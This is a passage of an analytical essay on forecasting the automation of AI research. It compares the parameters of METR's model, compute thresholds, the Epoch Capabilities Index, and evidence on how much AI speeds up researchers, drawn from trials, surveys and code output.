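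The settings for β don't pass this check. If staff and compute grew at the same rates in the past, β = 1.0 implies that software efficiency was zero less than a year before the start. This is impossible, so β = 1.0 is incompatible with fivefold software growth today and METR's growth rates for staff and compute. If β is 1.0 and software has improved steadily, current software growth would have to be about 2.2-fold a year.

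If software has grown a steady fivefold a year and automation has contributed little, METR's ranges for α and ζ restrict β to between 0.43 and 0.57. Much of the gap in software growth between the last two rows is therefore a disagreement about the past.

A fairer comparison sets β = 0.3 against β = 0.5, since published estimates of past growth vary too much to exclude either. After a year, these settings give software growth of 9.3x and 5.6x, and labour speedups of 2.7x and 2.5x. Software growth is still the better observable, but the gap is much smaller.

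### Converting the outputs and ranking them

Software growth is measured over a period, often a year, so the runs take longer to separate in measured data. The instantaneous growth rates at β = 0.3 and β = 1.0 first differ twofold between the sixth and seventh months, but growth over the preceding year doesn't differ twofold until month 12, when it is 6.9-fold in one run and 3.5-fold in the other.

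Labour speedup needs a conversion too, because Kwa's model treats automation as extra staff. A survey that matches the model would ask people how many additional colleagues AI's help is worth. Asking how many times faster they work should produce lower answers. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for faster work and Kwa's 0.2 for extra staff, 4.2 times the staff is equivalent to everyone working 1.7 times as fast, and 2.1 times the staff is equivalent to everyone working 1.3 times as fast.

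The table below gives separation dates based on invented errors: a factor of 1.5 in labour speedup, counted in staff, and a factor of 2 in software growth over the preceding year.

| Dispute | Labour speedup separates after | Software growth separates after |
|---|---|---|
| 1/v = 1.5 against 4.2 | 8 months | More than 2 years |
| β = 0.3 against 1.0 | 20 months | 12 months |
| β = 0.3 against 0.5 | More than 2 years | 22 months |

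If the survey asked about working speed and had the same error, the dispute about velocity would take about 16 months to settle instead of 8. The assumed error for software growth is optimistic, given that published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A team could get closer to it by applying one method consistently, because a constant bias affects estimates of changes in the growth rate less than estimates of the rate itself.

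Separation dates ignore how uncertain each rival's own prediction is. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, developed a sequential procedure for cases in which theory suggests several mechanisms and the experimenter wants to know which is right. Their criterion uses Shannon information, a measure of how much a result is expected to reduce uncertainty, and *Design of follow-up experiments for improving model discrimination and parameter estimation* notes that it can handle several candidate models at once. For two rivals whose predictions are equally uncertain, it amounts to ranking observables by this score:

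score = (gap between predictions)² / (measurement error² + spread of each rival's predictions²)

If the invented measurement errors are taken as standard deviations on a log scale, labour speedup scores 3.1 after a year in the dispute about velocity, and software growth scores 0.01. The score for labour speedup would halve if each rival's predictions of it also varied by as much as the measurement error. The modeller updates the probability of each rival after every measurement and then recalculates the scores, because an observable that helped eliminate one rival may be useless for choosing between the two that remain.

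### From one path to many draws

Most people would give a range for v and β instead of a single number, so one path per rival understates the overlap between them. To account for this, the modeller can simulate the test by picking a random draw from one rival, adding a random measurement error to its output, and calculating how probable that value is under each rival's full set of draws. Repeating this several hundred times gives the chance that a measurement on a given date will favour the correct rival, and the chance that it will favour the wrong one.

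The random errors matter even if the parameters are fixed. In a simple illustration on the blog Climate Lab Book, neighbouring regions passed the same warming threshold more than a decade apart because chance fluctuations came at different times. A separation date from one simulated history could be wrong for the same reason.

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes this kind of test for the Delta Programme, the Dutch plan for flood protection and freshwater supply. Analysts generated many artificial weather records for the current climate and for one that warms by 4°C by 2100, and checked when statistical tests would detect the change. In half the records, the tests detected a change in the yearly rainfall shortage at the 5% significance level between about 2025 and 2035, and a change in average summer river flow between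 about 2035 and 2045.

How reliable an observable must be depends on what people will do with the result. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest that a weak signal, with a significance level of up to 25%, can justify research or preparation, while a large investment needs a stronger one. They also count back from the date when an action must take effect. If a safety measure takes a year to prepare, even a very reliable observable comes too late if it separates the rival models only eight months before the measure is needed.

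Many draws can also show which combinations of parameters lead to a result. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert developed a method for this, called scenario discovery, to find the conditions under which a policy fails. The analyst runs a model with many combinations of inputs and marks the runs of interest (Bryant 2009, *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*). An algorithm then searches for "boxes", simple ranges of a few parameters that contain mostly marked runs. The usual algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), repeatedly trims a thin slice of the runs so that a higher proportion of the remaining runs are marked.

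Bryant judges a box by three measures. Density is the proportion of runs in the box that are of interest, coverage is the proportion of all interesting runs that the box contains, and interpretability falls as the number of boxes and restricted parameters rises. These goals conflict. In EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, which repeats an analysis by Bryant and Lempert, 89 of 882 runs are of interest. One box contains 45 runs, all of interest, but it misses the other 44 and restricts six parameters. An analyst who wanted a simpler rule would have to accept some uninteresting runs. Repeating the search on fresh draws is also worthwhile, because a box that disappears was probably an accident of the sample.

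Kwa's model has few enough parameters to find a box of parameter ranges by hand. Suppose the interesting runs are those in which labour speedup exceeds 4x after a year. With β at 0.65, every run with a starting automation share of at least 0.45 and a 1/v of at most 1.9 exceeds 4x. With a starting share of 0.25, even the fastest automation in METR's range gives only about 2.8x. A high labour speedup next year could therefore mean that automation is fast, or that AI was already doing more of the work than people thought.

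The growth of the excess over 1 avoids this ambiguity because it depends on v and effective compute but not directly on the starting share. In the run with fast automation, the excess grows 5.4-fold, from 0.6 to 3.2, while effective compute grows 12.5-fold. Dividing log 5.4 by log 12.5 gives 0.67, which is v.

Researchers at METR disagree about v. Kwa allows 1/v to be as low as 1.5, but according to the note, David Rein puts it between 2.1 and 4.2. At β = 0.65, Rein's range limits growth in the excess to about 3.3-fold in the first year. A reliable measurement near 5-fold would be strong evidence against his range, while one near 2-fold would be compatible with both.

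METR suggests other ways to estimate v that don't rely on surveys. Researchers could run several studies over time of AI's effect on productivity, list the tasks that AI automates each year, or give older models the work people now give to newer ones. The last method could produce an estimate immediately if researchers also know how much effective compute separates the models.

### Choosing a set of observables

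If no single observable serves every dispute, the modeller has to choose a set. In *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019) use models to rate indicators before collecting data. They score each indicator by multiplying its relevance (how strongly it responds to the uncertain quantity) by its observability (how accurately and precisely people can measure it). The set should cover every uncertainty that affects the decision with as few indicators as possible.

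Raso and colleagues use the example of flooding on the Niger River at Niamey, where both the typical size of the yearly flood peak and its variability are uncertain. The average peak over 15 years is fairly precise but responds very little to variability. The largest peak in 25 years responds to both quantities but is noisier. In records from 1985 to 2013, the average began to rise in 1997, and both indicators passed their trigger levels in 2012. They conclude that the average works as an early warning and the maximum as confirmation.

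Whether one ambiguous indicator is enough depends on the decision. At Niamey, higher levees are the right response whether floods have become larger or more variable, so the maximum alone would be enough. A government that only needs to know whether AI is improving faster than some limit could watch the growth of effective compute without determining whether v or β is responsible. But a government choosing between restricting automated research and restricting compute would need to know the cause, so it would have to watch labour speedup and software growth separately.

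Raso and colleagues warn that indicators which depend on each other can give a false sense of confirmation. In Kwa's model, labour speedup and automation share are the same quantity in different units. If a staff survey and an audit of automated tasks both point to fast automation, their agreement helps rule out errors in either measurement but provides no independent evidence about diminishing returns.

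## The compute needed for automated AI research

A measurement of labour speedup shows how much of AI research current AI systems can do. To forecast when AI will do nearly all of it, a model also needs a threshold, the effective compute at which that happens. Nobody can observe this threshold before AI crosses it, and central estimates of it differ by a factor of about 20,000.

### How models set the threshold

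The oldest way to estimate this compute is by comparison with the brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that a brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up, assuming roughly 10^15 per second over 30 years, and that all nervous systems in the course of evolution performed about 10^41. Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP draws on that report, so it rests on comparisons 17 orders of magnitude apart.

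Later models extrapolate time horizon or coding speedup to the level that an Automated Coder would need, rather than basing the estimate on the brain. METR's model needs only today's automation share and the velocity v. The table expresses each threshold as a multiple of the best AI's effective compute in mid-2026, assuming 13-fold growth a year. The row for the brain also assumes *GATE*'s figure for the largest training run of early 2025.

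| Method | Milestone | Central estimate | With other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the brain | AI can do all cognitive tasks | 2 million | 18, if AGI needs only 10^31 FLOP |
| Time horizon, from two hours to a working year | Automated Coder | 5,000 | 260, if each doubling takes 10% less progress than the last |
| Coding speedup, from 2x to 20x | Automated Coder | 90 | 24 to 9,000, if the excess over 1 doubles every 3.5 or 10 months |
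| METR's curve | AI can do 99% of research tasks | 600,000 | 600 to 600 million, across METR's range for v |

The estimates disagree partly because their milestones differ, since an Automated Coder need not be able to do all research. But METR's row spans a factor of a million for a single milestone, with only v varying. This spread is less alarming than it looks because growth is fast. At 13-fold a year, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by 11 months, so METR's row ranges from 2.5 years to almost 8.

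### Measuring the slope instead

If someone measures the automation share at two levels of effective compute, METR's curve gives both the velocity and the threshold. Call the shares f₁ and f₂ and the levels X₁ and X₂. The calculation uses the logit of each share, ln(f / (1 − f)), which rises in a straight line as the logarithm of effective compute rises:

v = (logit f₂ − logit f₁) / (ln X₂ − ln X₁)

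ln E = ln X₁ − logit f₁ / v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of research tasks. Suppose AI can do 40% of them now and 60% a year later, after effective compute has grown 13-fold. The logit of this share rises from −0.405 to 0.405 while the natural log of effective compute rises by ln 13, or 2.565, so the slope v is 0.81 / 2.565, or 0.32. E is then 3.6 times today's effective compute. The same line reaches 99% at about 7 million times today's level.

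Suppose the second measurement was wrong by 10 points in either direction. The multiples in the table are relative to effective compute at the first measurement.

| Second share | 1/v | Effective compute for half the tasks | Effective compute for 99% | Years from second measurement to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3 | 13 times | 55 trillion times | 11.3 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 3.6 times | 7 million times | 5.2 |
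| 70% | 2.1 | 2.3 times | 28,000 times | 3.0 |

The compute threshold for automating half the tasks is fairly reliable because it lies between the two measurements or at the edge of their range. The threshold for 99% lies far outside that range, and changing the estimated share of tasks automated from 50% to 70% shifts it by a factor of two billion. In METR's model, those two shares correspond to labour speedups of 2x and 3.3x, which could easily be indistinguishable in a staff survey.

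Waiting another year narrows the estimate of 1/v. If the true curve is the one in the middle row, the share after two years is 77%, and an error of 10 points then puts 1/v between 2.2 and 4.6 instead of between 2.1 and 6.3. Waiting does not help if the assumed curve has the wrong shape. METR chose a logistic curve because it is simple and because it seems natural that each gain in capability automates a constant fraction of the remaining work. A curve in which the last tenth of research tasks is much harder to automate would fit the early measurements just as well.

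Errors in effective compute affect the forecast less than errors in the share. If effective compute had grown 30-fold between the measurements instead of 13-fold, the threshold for 99% would rise from 7 million to 1.3 billion times today's level. But effective compute would also be growing faster, so the forecast would still be 5.2 years. The two growth estimates give different dates only if the growth rate changes. If training compute stopped growing at the second measurement and software kept its pace, the wait would be 8.2 years under the 13-fold estimate and 7.2 years under the 30-fold estimate.

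### Equal capability by what measure?

Both levels of effective compute in that calculation depend on a judgment about which AI systems are equally capable. Which of two systems has more effective compute can depend on the measure of capability used. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 compressed text better than o3, with a pretraining loss of 0.876 against 0.902, but scored lower on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 137 against 149.

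Index scores and pretraining loss diverge because reinforcement learning improves only the scores. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. The index is the better choice for a threshold of automated research because the AI doing the research has been through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, however, favours loss because it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do and is available before the later training begins.

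Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* rests on the framework from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives every AI system a capability c and every benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness a:

expected score = σ(a × (c − d))

A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The model is fitted by choosing the values that best reproduce all known scores. Two systems can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other systems link those tests. Only differences in capability affect the scores, so the units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit doesn't rely on any assumption about how capability depends on time or compute, so a modeller can study that relationship afterwards.

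Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, in data that Epoch AI published on the recent acceleration in index scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) has since introduced a method with better-justified intervals. The AI Futures Model assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year and scores rise by 15 points a year, each tenfold increase adds about 13.5 points. Gemini's interval then corresponds to a 3.2-fold range of effective compute, or five and a half months of progress.

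This interval omits the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four capability measures and found none in WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Effective compute defined by that test would show a different recent trend.

A modeller can also leave out FLOP and estimate how much each index point raises research productivity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would speed itself up without extra staff or compute if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though it has been rising. This version of the slope still depends on reported speedups, but it doesn't require knowing how much compute a company used.

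### Training compute and software efficiency

Epoch AI separates the effect of software from that of compute by combining index scores with estimates of the compute behind each system. In an invented example, suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points, and that a new system scores 8 points more than last year's did with equal compute. The software gain is then equivalent to using 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as much compute. Using real data, the *Rosetta Stone* paper estimated in December 2025 that software efficiency rises about sixfold a year.

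Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, the rate that METR's note assumes. If training compute has grown at the same rate, software accounts for about 65% of the growth in effective compute. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% to 80% for this share.

Figures for single training runs have proved much less reliable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan considers algorithms the main source of recent capability gains. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. McCandlish also thinks Anthropic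 trains more efficiently than its competitors, so estimates of their compute may not need the same correction.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information, had put Claude Opus 4 at about 3 × 10^26 operations, based on 50,000 chips. Within a day, on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he halved the number of chips and said he now guesses that they used a more precise number format, in which they do about half as many operations per second. Together the changes cut his estimate to about a quarter of the original. Not knowing the format can by itself make an outside estimate wrong by a factor of two. Nesov also points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and he thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models may well have exceeded 10^26 operations.

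### What this does to calibrated models

Modellers estimate software efficiency by subtracting the effect of compute from a capability gain, so if they overestimate compute, they underestimate software efficiency. Suppose that outsiders estimated 2024 compute correctly but overestimated 2026 compute fourfold. They would report yearly growth of 2.6-fold in training compute and sixfold in software efficiency, when the true rates were 1.3-fold and 12-fold. If they had overestimated compute fourfold in both years, their growth rates would be correct.

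Effective compute grows 15.6-fold a year in either case, so the correction doesn't affect a forecast that simply continues the trend. It matters a great deal for a forecast about a chip shortage or a cap on training runs, because with training compute frozen, effective compute grows sixfold a year in a model calibrated on the outside figures and 12-fold in a corrected one.

A further problem with METR's two equations is that C stands for both the compute that trains the best AI and the compute that researchers use in experiments. The two seem to have diverged at Anthropic. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Yet most of its training runs stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Part of the money goes to serving customers,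 but Kaplan also stresses how much compute goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP.

The user should therefore replace C with two series and correct both. If software grows sixfold a year and research compute grows 2.6-fold, steady progress requires a diminishing-returns exponent β of 0.45 (at α = 0.2 and ζ = 0.7, with staff doubling yearly). Raising only software growth, to 12-fold, lowers β to 0.32, which makes an intelligence explosion look considerably more likely. If research compute has also grown fourfold a year, as fast as Anthropic's spending, β returns to 0.45.

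Estimates of how fast laggards catch up have the same weakness. MIRI's figure of 16-fold to 60-fold a year comes from a line through the systems that reached each capability level with the least compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. That line may omit some Claude models that belong on it. Critics had already objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later systems could therefore match them with much less compute, without a comparable advance at the frontier.

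### Do algorithmic gains depend on scale?

Multiplying training compute by software efficiency makes sense only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested for savings that grow with scale and judged them negligible. It estimated that software efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by removing improvements from a small modern system and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted gain of 21.7-fold over the older LSTM design, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold. Even with additional improvements from the literature, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at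 small scale.

They then trained systems of several sizes and found that the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the LSTM grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The other scale-dependent gain came in 2022, when developers corrected how they divide compute between a larger model and more data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted for years partly because it did little harm until training runs became huge. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a log scale.

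That share is an extrapolation, since the largest system they trained had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size. But their conclusion about reference points doesn't depend on the exact share. Software efficiency measured against an LSTM rises every year that training runs get bigger, even if nobody invents anything, but it may show no progress over the same years when measured against an early Transformer. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is only 2.5-fold a year, less than half the *Rosetta Stone* rate, though it also ignores gains from later training.

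The dispute affects forecasts for a period when compute stops growing. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, and derive that time horizons grow in proportion to compute growth. A slowdown in chips would then slow both algorithmic progress and the growth of time horizons, and software progress could never accelerate without more compute. Because that last point is built into their model, it is not evidence against a software explosion.

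Davidson agrees that scale dependence makes an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, so training runs grow little between comparisons. In his hypothetical example, which uses a one-year gap, a company trains a system with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and calculates that its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26, a gain of about threefold. Some of this gain comes from the larger run, so the company also trains the 2026 algorithms with the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. It finds that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so the gain without any growth in compute is 2.5-fold. Davidson's argument is plausible for figures that a company updates every few months, but it does not apply to estimates that use a reference algorithm from 2012.

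### Which compute observables separate rivals early

Observers can use training compute to tell rival views about chip supply apart if companies disclose it. If one person expects training compute to grow 2.6-fold a year and another expects 1.5-fold, their forecasts differ by 20% after four months. A company could easily detect that difference in its own records. If outside estimates have a fourfold error, the forecasts would take two and a half years to differ by as much as the error.

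The runs of METR's model from the previous section provide a test of the index. At 13.5 points per tenfold increase, runs with β = 0.3 and β = 1.0 differ by about 4 points after a year, and by the full width of Gemini 3 Pro's interval after 17 months. Runs with fast and slow automation (1/v of 1.5 and 4.2) differ by only about 2 points after two years. The index alone is therefore almost no help in resolving a dispute about v, and the automation share has to be tracked as well.

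| Observable | Dispute | Earliest useful date |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, from company records | Chip supply and investment | About 4 months |
| Training compute, from outside estimates | Chip supply and investment | About 2.5 years |
| New algorithms trained with last year's compute | Whether software gains depend on scale | As soon as a company publishes the test |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Diminishing returns, β = 0.3 against 1.0 | About 17 months |
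| Epoch Capabilities Index | Automation velocity | More than 2 years |
| Automation share at two levels of effective compute | Threshold for half of research tasks | About a year |
| Automation share at two levels of effective compute | Threshold for 99% of research tasks | Several years, when the share is already high |

Davidson's test is the cheapest item in the table, since a company that has trained a frontier system can afford to train another on last year's smaller budget. Anthropic already publishes figures on how it allocates compute and how much of its research is done by AI. If it also published the result of this test each year, outsiders could separate software gains from the effect of larger training runs without learning the algorithms.

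## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers

The Epoch Capabilities Index hardly changes with automation velocity, so people who disagree about how fast AI is taking over research need data on the researchers. Published figures range from a 19% slowdown in early 2025 to informal reports of a 12x speedup in November 2026. Much of this range comes from differences in what people measured, though AI also improved a great deal in between.

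A diagnostic measurement has to distinguish the fast and slow paths in Kwa's model. After a year, the labour speedup is equivalent to having 4.2 times as many staff on the fast path and 2.1 times as many on the slow path, or to the same staff working about 1.7 and 1.3 times as fast.

### Randomised trials

In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

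METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table converts the changes in working time to coding speedups.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Coding speedup | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

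METR considers the later results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take the developer 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

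Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI speeds up eight of them by 1.2x and the other two by 10x. With AI, all ten take about 69 hours instead of 100, a speedup of 1.46x. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the speedup measured in the trial is only 1.2x.

Other problems probably bias the results in the same direction. Developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks, so the slowest work without AI may be missing from the data. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. If they counted time spent waiting for an agent, AI looked slower than it was.

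METR therefore treats the late-2025 estimates as a likely lower bound and thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, as well as trials with fixed tasks so that people can't choose tasks to suit the rules. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also prevent this, but more people would refuse, and the trial would need more participants to detect an effect.

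### What technical workers report

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and companies can easily run them on their own staff. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent thought AI made their work 3x as fast but, depending on the question, only 1.4x to 2x as valuable.

The speedup from AI can exceed the gain in value because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the project barely needed one, the dashboard adds little research value. METR thinks the gain in value is closer to what matters for AI progress, though people find it harder to estimate.

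In a question that fits Kwa's model unusually well, METR asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to hire as a replacement. This measures labour speedup in staff. METR expected higher answers to this than to a question about how long the respondent would need to produce equally valuable work alone, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. The answers were not clearly higher. Respondents may not distinguish the two kinds of speedup, so a modeller can't safely infer from the wording alone whether an answer of 2x refers to staff or working speed.

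The survey answers are probably too high. In METR's first trial, developers' estimates of the time AI saved were off by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR also reviewed seven respondents who gave at least two answers of 10x or more. Two had public work METR could check, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. The respondents also may not be representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered.

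The median respondent to METR's survey put the gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. The excess over 1x therefore grew 3.3-fold in the first year, from 0.3 to 1.0. In Kwa's model it grows 5.4-fold in a year on the fast path and 1.8-fold on the slow one, so METR's estimate falls roughly halfway between them. METR's estimate depends on respondents' memory of how useful AI was a year earlier.

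### Anthropic's staff surveys

Part of the seven-month rise from 1.25x to 4x in Anthropic's staff surveys may have come from changes in who answered. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x for Claude Opus 4.5, as wunan noted on the forum LessWrong. That survey covered fewer than 20 people, all heavy users. For Claude Opus 4.6, 16 people gave answers from 1.3x to 8x.

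The 4x figure comes from a larger poll in March 2026, in which 130 members of Anthropic's research teams compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI, which should exclude some of the dashboards. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

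METR had criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic framed the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

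For future surveys, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed and surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more objectively than the people using the tools. It also wants to ask the same people the same questions again, which would make the trend much more informative because a change in the answers could no longer come from a change in the sample.

### Records of what people produce

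Records avoid relying on people to judge their own speed, but we still have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI took 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to make each change by hand. It then added up the estimates for each day's work by 41 core contributors.

In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of those days contained more than 24 hours of unassisted work, compared with 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure is a weak baseline because it represents only two of 101 days. The third quarter of 2025 is a better one, with 0.7% of 422 days. Measured from then, the share rose more than tenfold in nine months.

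The judges usually agreed about which changes were larger but not about how long they would take. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something simpler. No one can calculate an average speedup from the published shares, because they describe only the most productive days, and a small rise in everyone's output could push many more days past 24 hours.

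The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day is a simpler measure, and it has risen eightfold. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of this code. Anthropic gives the baseline for the rise as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, so if the baseline includes 2025, the increase since 2024 is more than eightfold.

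Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the new code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of labour, because it hadn't planned to put that much work into them.

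A change in who writes code at the company probably doesn't explain the increase. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This doesn't prove that the tools caused all of the rise, because people may adopt a tool just when they have work that suits it.

### From merged code to labour speedup

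Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas function to convert eight times as much code into a labour speedup of 2.83x. The function raises M, the factor by which code output grew, to the power w, the share of working time spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets w at 0.5.

The formula assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. In reality, they might code less because AI has made it quick, or more because it has become so productive. Kwa allows for both with a more general function that has an additional parameter, ε, for how easily extra code can substitute for other research work. With g as the coding speedup per hour, the two equations are:

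labour speedup = (w × g^(ε − 1) + 1 − w)^(1/(ε − 1))

M = g^ε / (labour speedup)^(ε − 1)

For instance, if ε is 2 and g is 4.8, the labour speedup is 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5, or 2.9x. Code output is then 4.8² / 2.9, which is almost exactly the eightfold rise Anthropic recorded. The table gives solutions for other values of ε.

| Substitution (ε) | Coding speedup needed for 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour speedup |
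|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The labour speedup barely changes with how easily code can replace other work, because two effects cancel. When code can't replace other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code. When code replaces other work easily, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller coding speedup is enough.

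The cancellation is a coincidence that occurs because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4). If merged code rises to 20 times the baseline, varying ε from 0.5 to 2 will give labour speedups from 3.4x to 6.0x. The conversion will therefore become less reliable as AI writes more code, unless someone also measures how researchers spend their time.

w already matters much more than ε. Kwa uses w = 0.5 because it was roughly the median answer among people he asked, but he acknowledges substantial uncertainty. The Cobb-Douglas estimate falls to 1.9x at w = 0.3 and rises to 4.3x at w = 0.7, slightly above what Anthropic's staff reported.

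### What if the extra code is worth less?

AI may speed up the writing of routine code much more than the writing of code where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa considers a case in which coding time before AI was divided equally between the two kinds, and AI now speeds up the routine half by 23x and the other half by 2.8x. The labour speedup is then 2.49x. Other plausible divisions give 2.33x to 2.66x.

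AI also uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's rough central value of 1.83 gives a real increase of 4.4-fold at Anthropic and a labour speedup of about 2x.

A third objection is that much of the code does little for research. At METR, people now make tools to visualise how the tasks in a project depend on one another, or redo an entire statistical analysis for a single check. The formulas would already account for the low value of such work if researchers divided their time purely to maximise research progress, but some people write more code because doing it with AI is fun.

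Each objection alone lowers the estimate only modestly, because the labour speedup is calculated as the square root of the growth in useful code, but the objections can add up. If Anthropic's new code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains after adjusting for that is almost worthless, useful code has grown 2.7-fold and the labour speedup is 1.6x. If AI also speeds up the rest of research by 1.3x, the basic estimate rises from 2.8x to 3.2x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

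### Why Greenblatt estimated 1.55x

In April 2026, a few months before Kwa's analysis, Ryan Greenblatt argued that Anthropic's survey could not mean what it appeared to mean. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he takes 4x strictly to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every employee work four times as fast without AI. The speedup would apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding.

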